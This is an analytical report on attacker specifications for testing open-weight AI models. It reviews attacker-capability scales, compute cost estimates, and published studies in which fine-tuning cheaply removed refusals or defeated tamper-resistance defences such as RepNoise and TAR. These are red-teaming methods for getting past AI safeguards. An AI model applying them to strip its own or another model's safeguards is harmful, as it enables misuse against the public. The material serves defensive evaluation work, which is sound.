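RAND, an American research organisation, put attackers on a single scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to stop people stealing closed models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce its five levels of "operational capacity":

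| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2. Professional opportunist | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Criminal syndicate | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4. Leading cyber institution | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
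| 5. Top state priority | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Level 3 also includes insiders, who have fewer resources but far better access. Attackers at the top two levels have state powers such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

Every level includes the capacities of the levels below it, so a defence that stops level 3 should also stop levels 1 and 2. This makes the scale easy to use, but a single level can't describe an attacker whose budget and skill belong to different levels. Magic's undergraduate, for example, has the budget of level 3 and perhaps the skill of level 1. RAND accepts that a single scale is a simplification and tells readers to choose the level that fits best and adjust it.

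RAND's levels also describe skill at breaking into organisations. Attackers don't need that skill to obtain open weights, and ten experienced hackers may know nothing about reinforcement learning.

Tse and colleagues, at Concordia AI and Z.AI, wrote their categories for open-weight models and based them on what people can do to the weights:

- **Ordinary users** don't change the weights, but use published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
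- **Skilled developers** have a single server and public tools for fine-tuning and model editing. One such method is LoRA, which cuts the cost by training a small set of added weights.
- **Professional teams** can fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it.
- **Well-resourced actors** have money, computing power, expertise and private data comparable to a developer's.

These types correspond closely to the procedures a tester has to run, but they don't include budgets or deadlines. "Well-resourced" also means much more here than it might elsewhere, since an attacker as rich as a leading AI developer would be far beyond RAND's level 3.

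For a fine-tuning test, Zhang's attributes are probably the best starting point, because they can describe attackers who are strong in some respects and weak in others. Giving one figure for people, time and money, as RAND does, would make the attributes more precise, and Tse and colleagues' types would help separate easy fine-tuning from hard.

### Turning a label into test settings

The weapons threshold in Amazon's framework concerns "a non-subject matter expert". In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon and Nemesys Insights studied whether an AI model helped non-experts plan attacks. To recruit participants, they had to decide who counted as a non-expert.

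The team set education limits for each type of weapon. In biology, participants needed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology, but could not have finished a life sciences degree. For nuclear weapons, there was no minimum, and the maximum was two courses in nuclear science. The team invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants.

Each participant planned on behalf of an invented attacker with a one-page life story. The attacker was a lone extremist with $7,500 in total resources in the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, and a smuggler with $75,000 in the nuclear scenario. With these attackers, the model gave what the team defined as material help only in the radiological scenario.

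The study matched the attackers' education and money more closely than their time. Participants did their planning over one or two days, whereas three-quarters of the plots in Zhang's terrorism data took more than 20 days.

Gupta and colleagues tested people using a model, and didn't fine-tune it as an attacker might. In a fine-tuning test, the specification also has to determine how the laboratory trains the model. OpenAI's attacker for gpt-oss shows how much can remain undecided:

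| Zhang's attribute | What OpenAI stated | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Technical expertise and knowledge of machine learning | Changes weights (fourth of five) |
| Prior domain knowledge | Only that the attacker can collect data in the field | Open |
| Organisational capacity | Nothing | Open |
| Operational infrastructure | Strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning | Unclear, because the attacker might own it or rent it |
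| Financial capacity | A seven-figure budget for GPU hours | $1 million–$10 million |
| Time horizon | Nothing | Open |

The description leaves three attributes unspecified, each with five tiers, so it fits 125 kinds of attacker, even ignoring the uncertainty about infrastructure. It fits both a lone engineer with a weekend and a hundred-person organisation with a year.

### What $1 million buys

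Even the attribute that OpenAI put a figure on covers a wide range. Rental prices for chips depend on the supplier and the contract, so take $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 as an illustration:

$1,000,000 ÷ $2 = 500,000 GPU-hours

A budget of "seven figures" could be anything from $1 million to just under $10 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, about a quarter of the 2.1 million hours OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. At $4 an hour, it buys about an eighth. A budget just under $10 million, at $2 an hour, would pay for more than twice the model's original training.

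The number of training runs an attacker can buy with $1 million depends on their size. A week on 64 chips takes 64 × 168 = 10,752 GPU-hours and costs about $21,500 at $2 per GPU-hour, so the budget covers 46 such runs. At $4 per GPU-hour, it covers 23. Three days on one eight-chip server cost about $1,150 at the lower rate, so the attacker could afford more than 860 experiments of that size.

Time may limit the attacker before money does. In three months, an attacker can do only 13 one-week runs one after another. To spend the whole $1 million, the attacker would have to do about four runs at a time, and couldn't use lessons from one run to plan the others in the same batch. With the same budget and a full year, the attacker could learn from nearly every run before starting the next.

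How much computing an attacker can get for a given budget depends on whether they rent chips, buy them or already own them. At the purchase price of about $40,000 that Zhang gives for an H100, $1 million buys 25 chips, before the cost of servers or electricity. Running constantly for a year, they would provide 219,000 GPU-hours, less than half of what $1 million would rent at $2 an hour. But someone who already owns a cluster pays only the running costs. RAND makes a similar point about state hackers, who can reuse tools they have already built, so their next attack costs them far less than the full cost of developing one.

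### A worked example

Suppose OpenAI had specified the details it left out. The attacker is a group of six, including engineers who can fine-tune large models and one person with a master's degree in microbiology. The group has three months, $1 million for computing and another $100,000 for outside experts. It rents its chips and has no private datasets. All the figures below are invented or follow from the illustrative prices above.

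| Test setting | Value | Attributes behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 500,000 GPU-hours, including failed runs | Money |
| Training runs | Up to 46 one-week runs on 64 chips, about four at a time | Money, time |
| Data | Public datasets, and whatever the group can write, generate or buy | Knowledge, infrastructure, money |
| Expert hours | About 500 from its own microbiologist, and 1,000 hired at $100 an hour | Knowledge, organisation, money |
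| Tools | Web search, public training software and any scaffold the engineers can build | Technical skill, infrastructure |
| Attempts per task | 100 if a computer can check the answer, 5 if a person must | Time, money, knowledge |
| Calendar time | Three months from download to final test | Time |

The number of attempts is the least obvious setting. Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects the time and money an attacker has. Money is often a minor constraint. If the model runs on eight chips and each attempt takes half an hour, a hundred attempts cost about $800.

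Recognising the successful attempt is the harder problem. A hacker usually knows when an exploit has worked, but a novice with a hundred different laboratory protocols may not know which one is right, and trying them all would take months. Pass@100 would therefore exaggerate what the novice could do, even if the novice could easily pay for a hundred attempts. An expert could reject many of the bad protocols on sight, so the attacker's prior knowledge should affect the choice of k in pass@k as much as the budget does.

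A laboratory doesn't have to copy every constraint on the attacker. With more staff and better software, it might do three months of the attacker's work in three weeks. It could also spend less than the attacker and estimate the effect of the remaining money. Microsoft's framework takes this second approach, requiring testers to extrapolate to the resources that attackers would have. Readers need to know which constraints the laboratory matched and which it estimated.

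Zhang wants developers to fix the attacker profile before testing, as medical researchers do with their plans for analysing trials. Otherwise a developer could run several tests and then describe whichever attacker the model withstood.

Existing reporting standards only partly cover an attacker's money, skill and time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests that covers the threat model, the elicitation techniques and the number of evaluation runs. But evaluation runs repeat the test to show how noisy the score is, and are different from an attacker's attempts to retrain the model. The summary checklist has no separate item for the attacker's money or time.

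### A plausible attacker or the worst one?

Developers also disagree about how strong the attacker should be. Gupta and colleagues chose people with a little scientific training and a small budget. Wallace and colleagues wanted to estimate what the most sophisticated attackers could do with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues want tests of open weights to track the "upper envelope" of what a well-resourced actor could extract.

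The first reason to specify a plausible attacker is that expensive plots have historically been rare. Strong attackers may also gain less from a model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares an attacker's resources to a partly built ladder, to which AI adds some of the missing rungs. A state weapons programme already has experts and laboratories, while a novice may lack almost everything. A test that assumes an expert attacker could miss the point at which the model starts to help people without that expertise.

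There may also be many more weak attackers than strong ones. As RAND notes, the chance that at least one attack succeeds rises with the number of attempts. If 1,000 weak attackers each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, so together they would be more of a danger than a single strong attacker with a 10% chance.

A test that assumes a very strong attacker can be impossible to pass. Zhang notes that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If developers of open weights had to rule this out for every release, they might have to withhold models that would do little for ordinary criminals. Researchers, defenders and people who need to run a model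 on their own machines would then lose the benefits of those models.

A specification based on typical plots, however, would have excluded Aum Shinrikyo. Nearly all the European plots cost less than $50,000, but the cult, which wasn't a state, spent more than a thousand times that amount. If one rare attack could kill far more people than all the common ones together, the typical attacker is a poor guide to the risk. And because nobody can recall the weights, an attack that only a rich group can afford at release may be cheap a few years later.

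For open weights, the better argument is for testing against a worst-case attacker, as long as the specification limits that attacker's resources. The test can leave out anyone able to train an equally capable model from scratch, as OpenAI's did. The strongest attacker worth testing is therefore one who would still save a lot by starting from these weights.

Starting with the $5 million attacker can also save work. If the model stays well below the danger threshold after that attack, weaker attackers are probably covered too, provided the laboratory hasn't missed a cheap method. If the model crosses the threshold, the laboratory can repeat the test with $500,000 and then $50,000 to estimate how much money an attacker needs. If only the $5 million attack makes the model dangerous, testing just the $50,000 attacker would miss the problem. The developer could still decide to release the model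 after the larger test, but it would have to defend that decision openly.

### When one person alters the weights and another uses them

The difference between plausible and worst-case attackers shrinks once someone republishes an altered model. Tse and colleagues explain that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and release the result for ordinary users to download and run. Those users benefit from the team's skill, data and computing power without repeating its work.

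Zhang's graduate researcher, for instance, has less than $1,000 and can run a model but can't change its weights. The researcher could still use a version of the model fine-tuned in biology if someone else had spent $1 million training it and then published it. A tester who took the profile literally would skip fine-tuning and miss this possibility.

Some of the attributes don't come with the file. The researcher would still need a laboratory, materials and enough knowledge to notice mistakes, and would have to pay to run the model. If the model needed eight rented chips at $2 per chip per hour, $1,000 would last about 62 hours.

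Tse and colleagues also point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which they think concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But if one group pays for the fine-tuning and republishes the modified model, other users pay only to run it, which removes much of this obstacle. Users with very little money may still be unable to run the largest models for long.

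It is less certain that a skilled team would publish a dangerous model. A criminal group or a government might keep it secret to protect its advantage. People have readily published thousands of models with the refusals removed, but that doesn't show they would share the product of an expensive training run in a dangerous field.

The person who fine-tunes the model need not intend harm. In METR's example, a biology start-up retrains a model and publishes the new weights. Looking only for groups with both the skill to fine-tune and the wish to attack would miss this route.

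A specification should therefore describe both the person who alters the weights and the person who uses them. The first description determines the training compute, the training data and the number of runs. The second determines how much expert help the user has during the test, how many answers the user can check, and which materials and equipment are available. If the two are the same person, as they may be in a well-funded hacking group, the laboratory should say so.

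The design basis threat (DBT) used in nuclear security is a partial precedent. It lists help from an insider separately from the attackers' own skills, because a group can use knowledge that none of its members has. The equivalent for open weights would be an entry for outside help, stating which altered models the laboratory assumes other people will publish and how soon.

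## How much more can an attacker extract with more effort and more time?

Removing the refusals from a small open-weight model costs an attacker a few dollars in computing, and most defences researchers have built into the weights raise that cost only slightly. Teaching a model a dangerous subject it never learned costs much more, mainly because good training material is hard to get.

Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in training steps. In each step, the training software runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights once. The number of steps is a poor measure of how much computing an attack takes, because one team's batch may hold four examples and another's 64, and each step takes more computing on a larger model. Some researchers instead count tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads. GPU-hours are the easiest of the three measures to convert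 into a dollar cost.

### The price of removing refusals

In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked three open models with about three to eight billion parameters. They tried supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for producing them. They then gave each altered model 313 harmful requests, and tested it on school mathematics to see whether the attack had damaged its general ability.

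| Model | Attack | Steps | GPU-hours | Unsafe answers, before and after | Maths score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Supervised | 500 | 1.00 | 9% → 65% | 81% → 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Reinforcement | 100 | 1.33 | 9% → 73% | 81% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised | 500 | 1.50 | 6% → 68% | 89% → 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement | 100 | 1.67 | 6% → 79% | 89% → 89% |
| Ministral-8B | Supervised | 500 | 1.83 | 20% → 71% | 73% → 43% |
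| Ministral-8B | Reinforcement | 100 | 1.83 | 20% → 84% | 73% → 75% |

The supervised rows show whichever of three settings produced the most unsafe answers. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, every attack in the table cost less than $4.

Reinforcement learning produced a more compliant and more capable model than supervised training did, for nearly the same money. Supervised training at the gentlest setting did less damage to the model's mathematical ability but removed fewer refusals. Feng and colleagues tried only three settings, so a more careful attacker might do better with supervised training than they did. Still, their results suggest that at this scale the choice of method matters more than a few extra dollars.

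They also rewrote multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge to make the malicious purpose obvious. The released 7-billion-parameter model answered 15% correctly, and 65% after reinforcement learning. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the released model was probably refusing many of the questions, and much of the 50-point gain probably reflects compliance rather than new knowledge.

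Feng and colleagues compared the compute used in these attacks with the compute needed to avoid refusal training altogether. An attacker could teach a freshly pre-trained model to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. Three published projects of that kind used between 500 and 2,560 GPU-hours, roughly 270 to 1,400 times as much as the most compute-intensive attack in the table. Feng and colleagues conclude that attackers will prefer to fine-tune the finished model.

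The comparison also shows a limit on how much a defence can add to an attacker's costs. If a developer publishes the pre-trained version alongside the finished model, an attacker who can't break the finished model's defences can start from the pre-trained version instead. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $1,000 to $5,000 for models of this size, so even a perfect defence of the finished model would add only a few thousand dollars. That might deter someone with $500, but it would matter little to the attacker OpenAI specified for gpt-oss, who has a seven-figure budget.

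### Training for longer

Defences against malicious fine-tuning try to make the attack fail or make the resulting model useless. Some train the model so that its refusals survive small changes to the weights. Others train it so that it loses its general ability if an attacker restores the harmful behaviour.

The developer must choose a defence before release, whereas the attacker can look at the released weights and then decide how long to train. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed 15 defences and found that each protects against a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated training run. They tested six of the defences on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. The attack trained on 9,000 harmful questions and answers three times over, for 3,375 steps. They ran it at three strengths and measured the model at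 21 points during training.

An automated judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. General ability is the share of 600 ordinary test questions that the model answered correctly. These are some of the results at the highest strength:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
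| VAA on Qwen3-8B | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527. The undefended model reached 0.528 after the same attack, so the defences had made almost no difference by the end.

In all 72 runs against defended models, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, but the increases varied widely, from a negligible 0.022 to 0.520, with an average of 0.372. In most of the runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as the undefended model needed.

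VAA on Zephyr is the main exception, but the defence weakened the model before anyone attacked it. The defended model started with a general ability of 0.425, against 0.664 for the undefended one, so honest users would have lost about a third of its ability. On Qwen3, the same defence let harmfulness rise, but the attacked model lost almost half of its general ability. An attacker who only wants abusive text might accept that loss, but one who wants help with a difficult technical plan probably couldn't.

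Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, and their longer attack repeated the same 9,000 examples. An attacker who spent the extra time collecting better examples might gain more.

They also recommend doubling the number of attack steps to see whether the attack still improves, a simple check from earlier research on attacks against AI systems. Few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. A laboratory could apply the same check to its own malicious fine-tuning. If the score is still rising when time runs out, the final score reflects the time available more than the model's limits.

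### Defences that train against longer attacks

One response is to prepare the model for a longer attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does this with a method called PATCHER. The developer attacks a copy of the model for a few hundred steps and records how far the weights have moved, then trains the original to keep giving safe answers when its weights shift by that amount. The process is repeated 15 times. Earlier methods simulated a new attack for nearly every defensive step, which made long simulations impractical. PATCHER reuses each simulated attack for up to 1,000 steps.

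PATCHER's developers tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, with a 2,000-step attack that mixed 200 harmful examples with 800 mathematics problems. On one set of harmful requests, the defended model complied with 18%, compared with 56% for a model that had only ordinary refusal training. The gap stayed about the same when the attack ran longer but narrowed when the attacker had more examples, so fresh data helped the attacker more than extra passes through old data. On the larger Llama3-8B, after the same attack, the defended model complied with 56% of requests and the ordinary one with 91%.

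The size of the benefit depends on who judges the answers. Averaged over three sets of requests, the original AI judge found that the ordinary model complied with 51% and the model defended by PATCHER with 21%. When PATCHER's developers repeated the scoring with four other AI judges, the ordinary model's average fell to between 14% and 22%, and the defended model's to between 10% and 17%. The defended model still complied less often under every judge, but the gap was three to six points instead of thirty. The larger figure has some support, because a student who labelled 650 answers by hand marked 137 as harmful and the original judge marked 139. But one student's labels are weak evidence for choosing between judges, and a laboratory that reports a single judge's score could be overstating or understating its result by a wide margin.

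### Trying again with other settings

PATCHER's developers then changed the attack while keeping the model and the number of steps the same. Changing one ordinary training setting raised average compliance from 21% to 64%. Average compliance ranged from 4% to 64% across 11 variations in the data and training settings. A tester who used only the weakest variation would have concluded that the defence was almost perfect, but an attacker can try all 11 and keep the most effective one.

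*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) had already shown this problem in two earlier defences. The developers of one, RepNoise, had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples. Running the attack five times with different random orders was enough to make the defence fail. The original code had shuffling turned off, so RepNoise's developers could have repeated their test many times without discovering the weakness.

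The other defence was TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Its developers had tested it against 28 attacks and, according to Qi and colleagues, claimed it resisted up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues mostly kept to 1,000 steps and still found that the defence could fail when they changed the random order. Small changes to the training software, training settings or wording of the test prompt also greatly changed their results for the two defences. The abstract of the 2025 version of the TAR paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

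That lower figure agrees with other evidence. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other people attack those defences, even the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

The attacker specification should include the number of runs as well as their length, because the outcome varies so much from run to run. If an attack has a one-in-five chance of breaking a defence, depending on the random order of the data, a tester who runs it once will probably see the defence hold. If the runs are independent, an attacker who tries five times has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8^5), and one who tries 20 times has about a 99% chance. At under $4 a run, 20 runs cost less than $80.

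Repetition can also make up for a lack of skill. Someone who doesn't know why one training setting works better than another can try 50 combinations and keep the best. At 1.83 GPU-hours each, that comes to about 92 GPU-hours, or $183. An ordinary script can run the search overnight. An AI agent that could write the training code, fix its errors and choose what to try next would further reduce the skill needed. A specification that limits the attacker to basic machine-learning knowledge could therefore become too weak as agents improve.

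Automated search, like repeated attempts at a task, works best when a computer can recognise success. It therefore removes much of the skill needed to strip out safeguards, because a script can count refusals, but less of the skill needed to add dangerous biological knowledge. An agent might be able to train a model for hacking with little expert help, though OpenAI's own training on hacking puzzles barely raised gpt-oss's score.

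### Teaching a model what it never learned

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, which is one reason it is so easy to undo. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from acquiring such knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first filtered out documents that mentioned hazardous biology. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents, and their full filtering process added less than 1% to the compute used in training.

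O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on 24,453 scientific documents about the subject that had been filtered out. Each attack covered the documents twice, totalling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps, and took around 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas defences added after pre-training had failed at least ten times sooner. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text taught the filtered models no hazardous biology, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. A company adapting an open model for its own business could remove a defence like that by accident.

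The filtered models' resistance is impressive compared with earlier defences, but the attack took only 34 GPU-hours, or $68 at $2 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the attack was not very large and that someone who can run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. The experiment stopped at 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show where the resistance ends.

The original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack. Training on that many tokens at the same speed would take an attacker about 61,000 GPU-hours and cost $123,000. With $1 million, an attacker could therefore repeat the model's entire training several times with the dangerous documents put back in. Filtering can't stop an attacker with that budget when the model is this small. Retraining costs more with a larger model or more text, so filtering could protect a much larger model better, but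 O'Brien and colleagues didn't test one.

The biology start-up in METR's example might retrain an open model on this scale for commercial reasons and put back the material that the original developer had filtered out. To allow for this, a tester has to consider the largest retraining that a legitimate company would pay for, which may be well above the budget of any likely criminal group.

### When data costs more than computing

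O'Brien and colleagues suspect that training data may limit attackers more than computing does. The documents in their attack came from WMDP, a public project on hazardous knowledge whose datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, nearly 3,000 times the $68 the attack spent on computing. The team estimates that a good attack dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert help. Truly dangerous material could be even harder to assemble, because WMDP deliberately keeps to fairly harmless topics that only resemble the dangerous ones.

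The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. WMDP's cost includes writing test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. Nobody has measured how the quality or price of a dataset affects what a model learns from it. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, say it is unclear how much of an obstacle data is. If data is a serious obstacle, an attacker specification that gives only a computing budget leaves out the larger expense.

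An attacker may also not need training data, because supplying the relevant text with each question was enough for the filtered models to answer well. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models blocked this method. But when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned the models and supplied the text, all of the defences failed. Each defence had resisted one of these methods, and using both took little more effort than using one.

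It is less clear how much this would help a real attacker. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can find the right paper can also read it. The model adds more if the person can't understand the paper or wouldn't know which one to look for. According to Casper and colleagues, no one has tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject but can search the web does as well on complex tasks as one that has it. They suspect the model with the knowledge would have an advantage, because human experts search their own field better than novices do.

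### The attacker behind a claim of durability

A defence can look strong because its developers assumed a weak attacker. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is unusually open about the limits it places on the attacker. Its method inserts a component that stops a model from learning from harmful examples, and in six tests it kept harmful compliance close to its level before the attack. The assumed attacker has one 80-gigabyte chip and around 100 harmful examples, and doesn't delete, replace or bypass the component. Zloczower and colleagues gave their attacker 90 times as many examples.

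Huang and colleagues reason that bypassing the component would cost much more than ordinary fine-tuning, and that an attacker with far more resources could train a separate harmful model anyway. The second point is fair, but it doesn't cover the wide range of attackers between one with a single chip and one who can build a model. Someone with $20,000 could rent a single chip for more than a year at $2 an hour and spend much of that time looking for a way around the component. The developer would also have to lock part of the model, for example by encrypting it, so the method suits a partly open release better than a fully open one.

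Feng and colleagues developed TokenBuncher, a defence against attacks that use reinforcement learning. It makes the model's answers to harmful requests so predictable that the attacker's training has little variety to reward. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it cut unsafe answers after an attack from 79% to 0.3%, and it held up when they varied the attack in several ways. They assume that the attacker can fine-tune a model but can't afford larger training runs of 500 GPU-hours or more, which puts the attacker's budget somewhere below $1,000. They also suggest combining TokenBuncher with another defence if the attacker starts with supervised training. The results are promising, but RepNoise and TAR also looked promising until other people attacked them.

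Qi and colleagues think developers should either test a broad claim against every kind of change to the weights or limit the claim to a clearly described attacker. They compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 safe can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. Buyers know how much protection they are getting and that a burglar with more time or better tools might get in.

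The comparison works well for tools and less well for time. Fifteen minutes is a useful figure because a burglar can't stay in a building indefinitely, and an alarm may bring the police. Nuclear plants likewise delay attackers until help arrives. Nothing interrupts a person who has downloaded a model, so a defence that lasts for 1,000 steps doesn't give anyone time to respond. It increases the money, data and skill an attacker needs, and a developer can describe it more honestly in those terms.

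### What the same budget buys later

An attacker with a fixed budget becomes stronger over time, because chips become cheaper to use and researchers find training methods that need less computing. Let B be the budget, p the price of a GPU-hour on the day of release, h the yearly growth in computing per dollar, and a the yearly growth in what a given amount of computing can achieve. After t years, the budget buys the equivalent of

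C(t) = (B ÷ p) × (h × a)^t

GPU-hours at release-day prices and with release-day methods.

If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year and better methods double what that computing achieves, a dollar achieves 2.8 times as much each year. Nobody can know the true rates in advance, so the table also shows a slow case of 1.5 and a fast case of 4.5. All three are illustrative assumptions, and the starting price is again $2 per GPU-hour.

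| Budget | Yearly growth | At release | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1.5 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 22,500 |
| $20,000 | 2.8 | 10,000 | 28,000 | 78,400 |
| $20,000 | 4.5 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 202,500 |
| $1 million | 1.5 | 500,000 | 750,000 | 1.1 million |
| $1 million | 2.8 | 500,000 | 1.4 million | 3.9 million |
| $1 million | 4.5 | 500,000 | 2.3 million | 10.1 million |

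In the middle case, $20,000 buys as much after two years as about $157,000 did at release. Matching what $1 million bought at release takes 3.8 years in the middle case, almost ten years in the slow case, and about two years and seven months in the fast case. A laboratory that tests only a $20,000 attacker is therefore implicitly making a prediction about these rates.

The growth also affects which attackers a laboratory can reasonably leave out. OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, and its specification excludes anyone who could build an equally good model from scratch. In the middle case, $1 million buys the equivalent of that much computing after about 17 months. The attacker would still need the data and expertise, but could afford the computing. By then, the attacker might also have less reason to want gpt-oss, because better open models would probably be available.

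The formula can exaggerate the danger. Rental prices can rise when chips are scarce, and a discovery that makes pre-training more efficient may not help much with fine-tuning. The formula also leaves out costs that fall slowly or not at all, such as a microbiologist's time.

The computing for the *Deep Ignorance* attack cost $68, and in the middle case the same computing would cost about $9 two years later. If the attacker also had to spend $200,000 on data, that $59 saving would be negligible. But if somebody published a suitable dataset, the total cost would drop from about $200,000 to less than $70 in a day. A developer judging how long its test results will stay valid may therefore learn more from watching for new datasets than from following chip prices.

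## Is a laboratory's own fine-tuning a credible upper bound?

When a laboratory fine-tunes its own model as an attacker would and the result stays under the danger threshold, it has learned what one team could do with that model. To call the score an upper bound, the laboratory has to add that no attacker within the specification could do better. That claim needs six premises:

1. The laboratory used at least as much computing power as the attacker could.
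2. Its training methods were at least as good.
3. Its data was at least as good.
4. The tools it gave the model were at least as good.
5. It had at least as much time, or could make up for having less.
6. Its tests track real danger, so a model that scores low can't do much harm.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is a good case to check them against, because OpenAI described it in unusual detail.

### Computing power and methods

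OpenAI's case is strongest on methods. Wallace and colleagues used the reinforcement learning system behind the company's own reasoning models, which hardly any outsider could match. They expected only modest gains because gpt-oss had already had a lot of this training before release, and the cybersecurity results fit that expectation. Reinforcement learning on hacking puzzles barely changed the score, and two other methods added at most four points. If gpt-oss had much untapped hacking skill, at least one of these methods should have brought some of it out.

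However, the same team ran all of these methods on similar puzzles in a similar terminal, so a shared flaw would have lowered every score. Many of the model's failures came from mishandled tools and wasted time, which a better scaffold might have fixed. The small gains could mean that the model was near its limit or that the attack was mediocre.

There are also many ways to alter a model that OpenAI didn't report trying. Casper and colleagues list pruning (deleting some of the weights), quantisation (storing them less precisely), merging the weights of two models, and distillation, among others. They say nobody yet knows which attacks a thorough test needs. Most of these methods are better known for weakening safeguards than for adding skill, so leaving them out matters less once the model has stopped refusing. The exceptions are merging and distillation, which can bring in ability from another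 model.

The premise about computing power is hard to check because OpenAI hasn't said how much its own runs used, though it could easily have outspent an attacker with a seven-figure budget. Wallace and colleagues plot a biology score rising well past the expert baseline during training, but the plot can't show what further training would have added. Doubling the number of steps, as Zloczower and colleagues recommend for tests of defences, would have shown whether the model was still improving.

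### What tampering experiments can bound

The best evidence that fine-tuning can provide an upper bound comes from Che and colleagues. They applied eight unlearning methods to one small Llama model, saving several versions at different stages of training, for a total of 65. They attacked each version with five kinds of adversarial prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers. On 64 of the 65, the better fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt.

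In a harder check, the UK AI Security Institute ran a private prompt attack that most of the team had never seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models, so the number of exceptions rose from one to five. A tester who had treated the fine-tuning score as a ceiling on prompt attacks would still have been right most of the time. That is useful to a company that serves a closed model and worries about prompts nobody has thought of yet.

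A developer of open weights has to show that its own fine-tuning sets an upper bound on what attackers could achieve with theirs, which Che and colleagues didn't test. Their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, on versions of a single model. Only one defence, TAR, held up fairly well, and Qi and colleagues had already broken it with longer attacks. TAR's result may therefore be due more to the short attacks than to a lasting loss of knowledge.

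Another of their results partly supports the laboratory. In a statistical analysis of 11 attacks on the 65 models, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked. If attacks mostly exploit the same few weaknesses, testing a few well-chosen ones could stand in for testing many others. But the two attacks that fine-tuned models on biology papers differed from the rest, and noticeably from each other. The results of one fine-tuning recipe are therefore a poor guide to what another would achieve, and an upper bound for open weights depends on that comparison.

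### Data and tools

OpenAI's private datasets are the main evidence for the premise about data. Outsiders didn't have OpenAI's questions on tacit laboratory knowledge or the browsing data behind Deep Research. But for its fine-tuning to be an upper bound, a laboratory needs better data in the particular field the attacker cares about, and a general advantage doesn't guarantee that. A criminal group with records of its own successful break-ins, for example, could train on real software flaws, which OpenAI's dataset lacked.

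OpenAI's specification covers even a group this unusual, because it assumes an attacker who can collect training data for harmful capabilities. Much of what OpenAI trained on was ordinary science, such as graduate-level biology questions and exercises in naming organic molecules. The attacker in the specification may well have better training data than the one OpenAI simulated.

The premise about tools looks even weaker. OpenAI gave the model little more than a browser or a terminal. Wallace and colleagues say that specialised security software or a more elaborate scaffold might have raised the scores. In OpenAI's favour, the one scaffold it studied closely, which chose among several next steps, added little to them.

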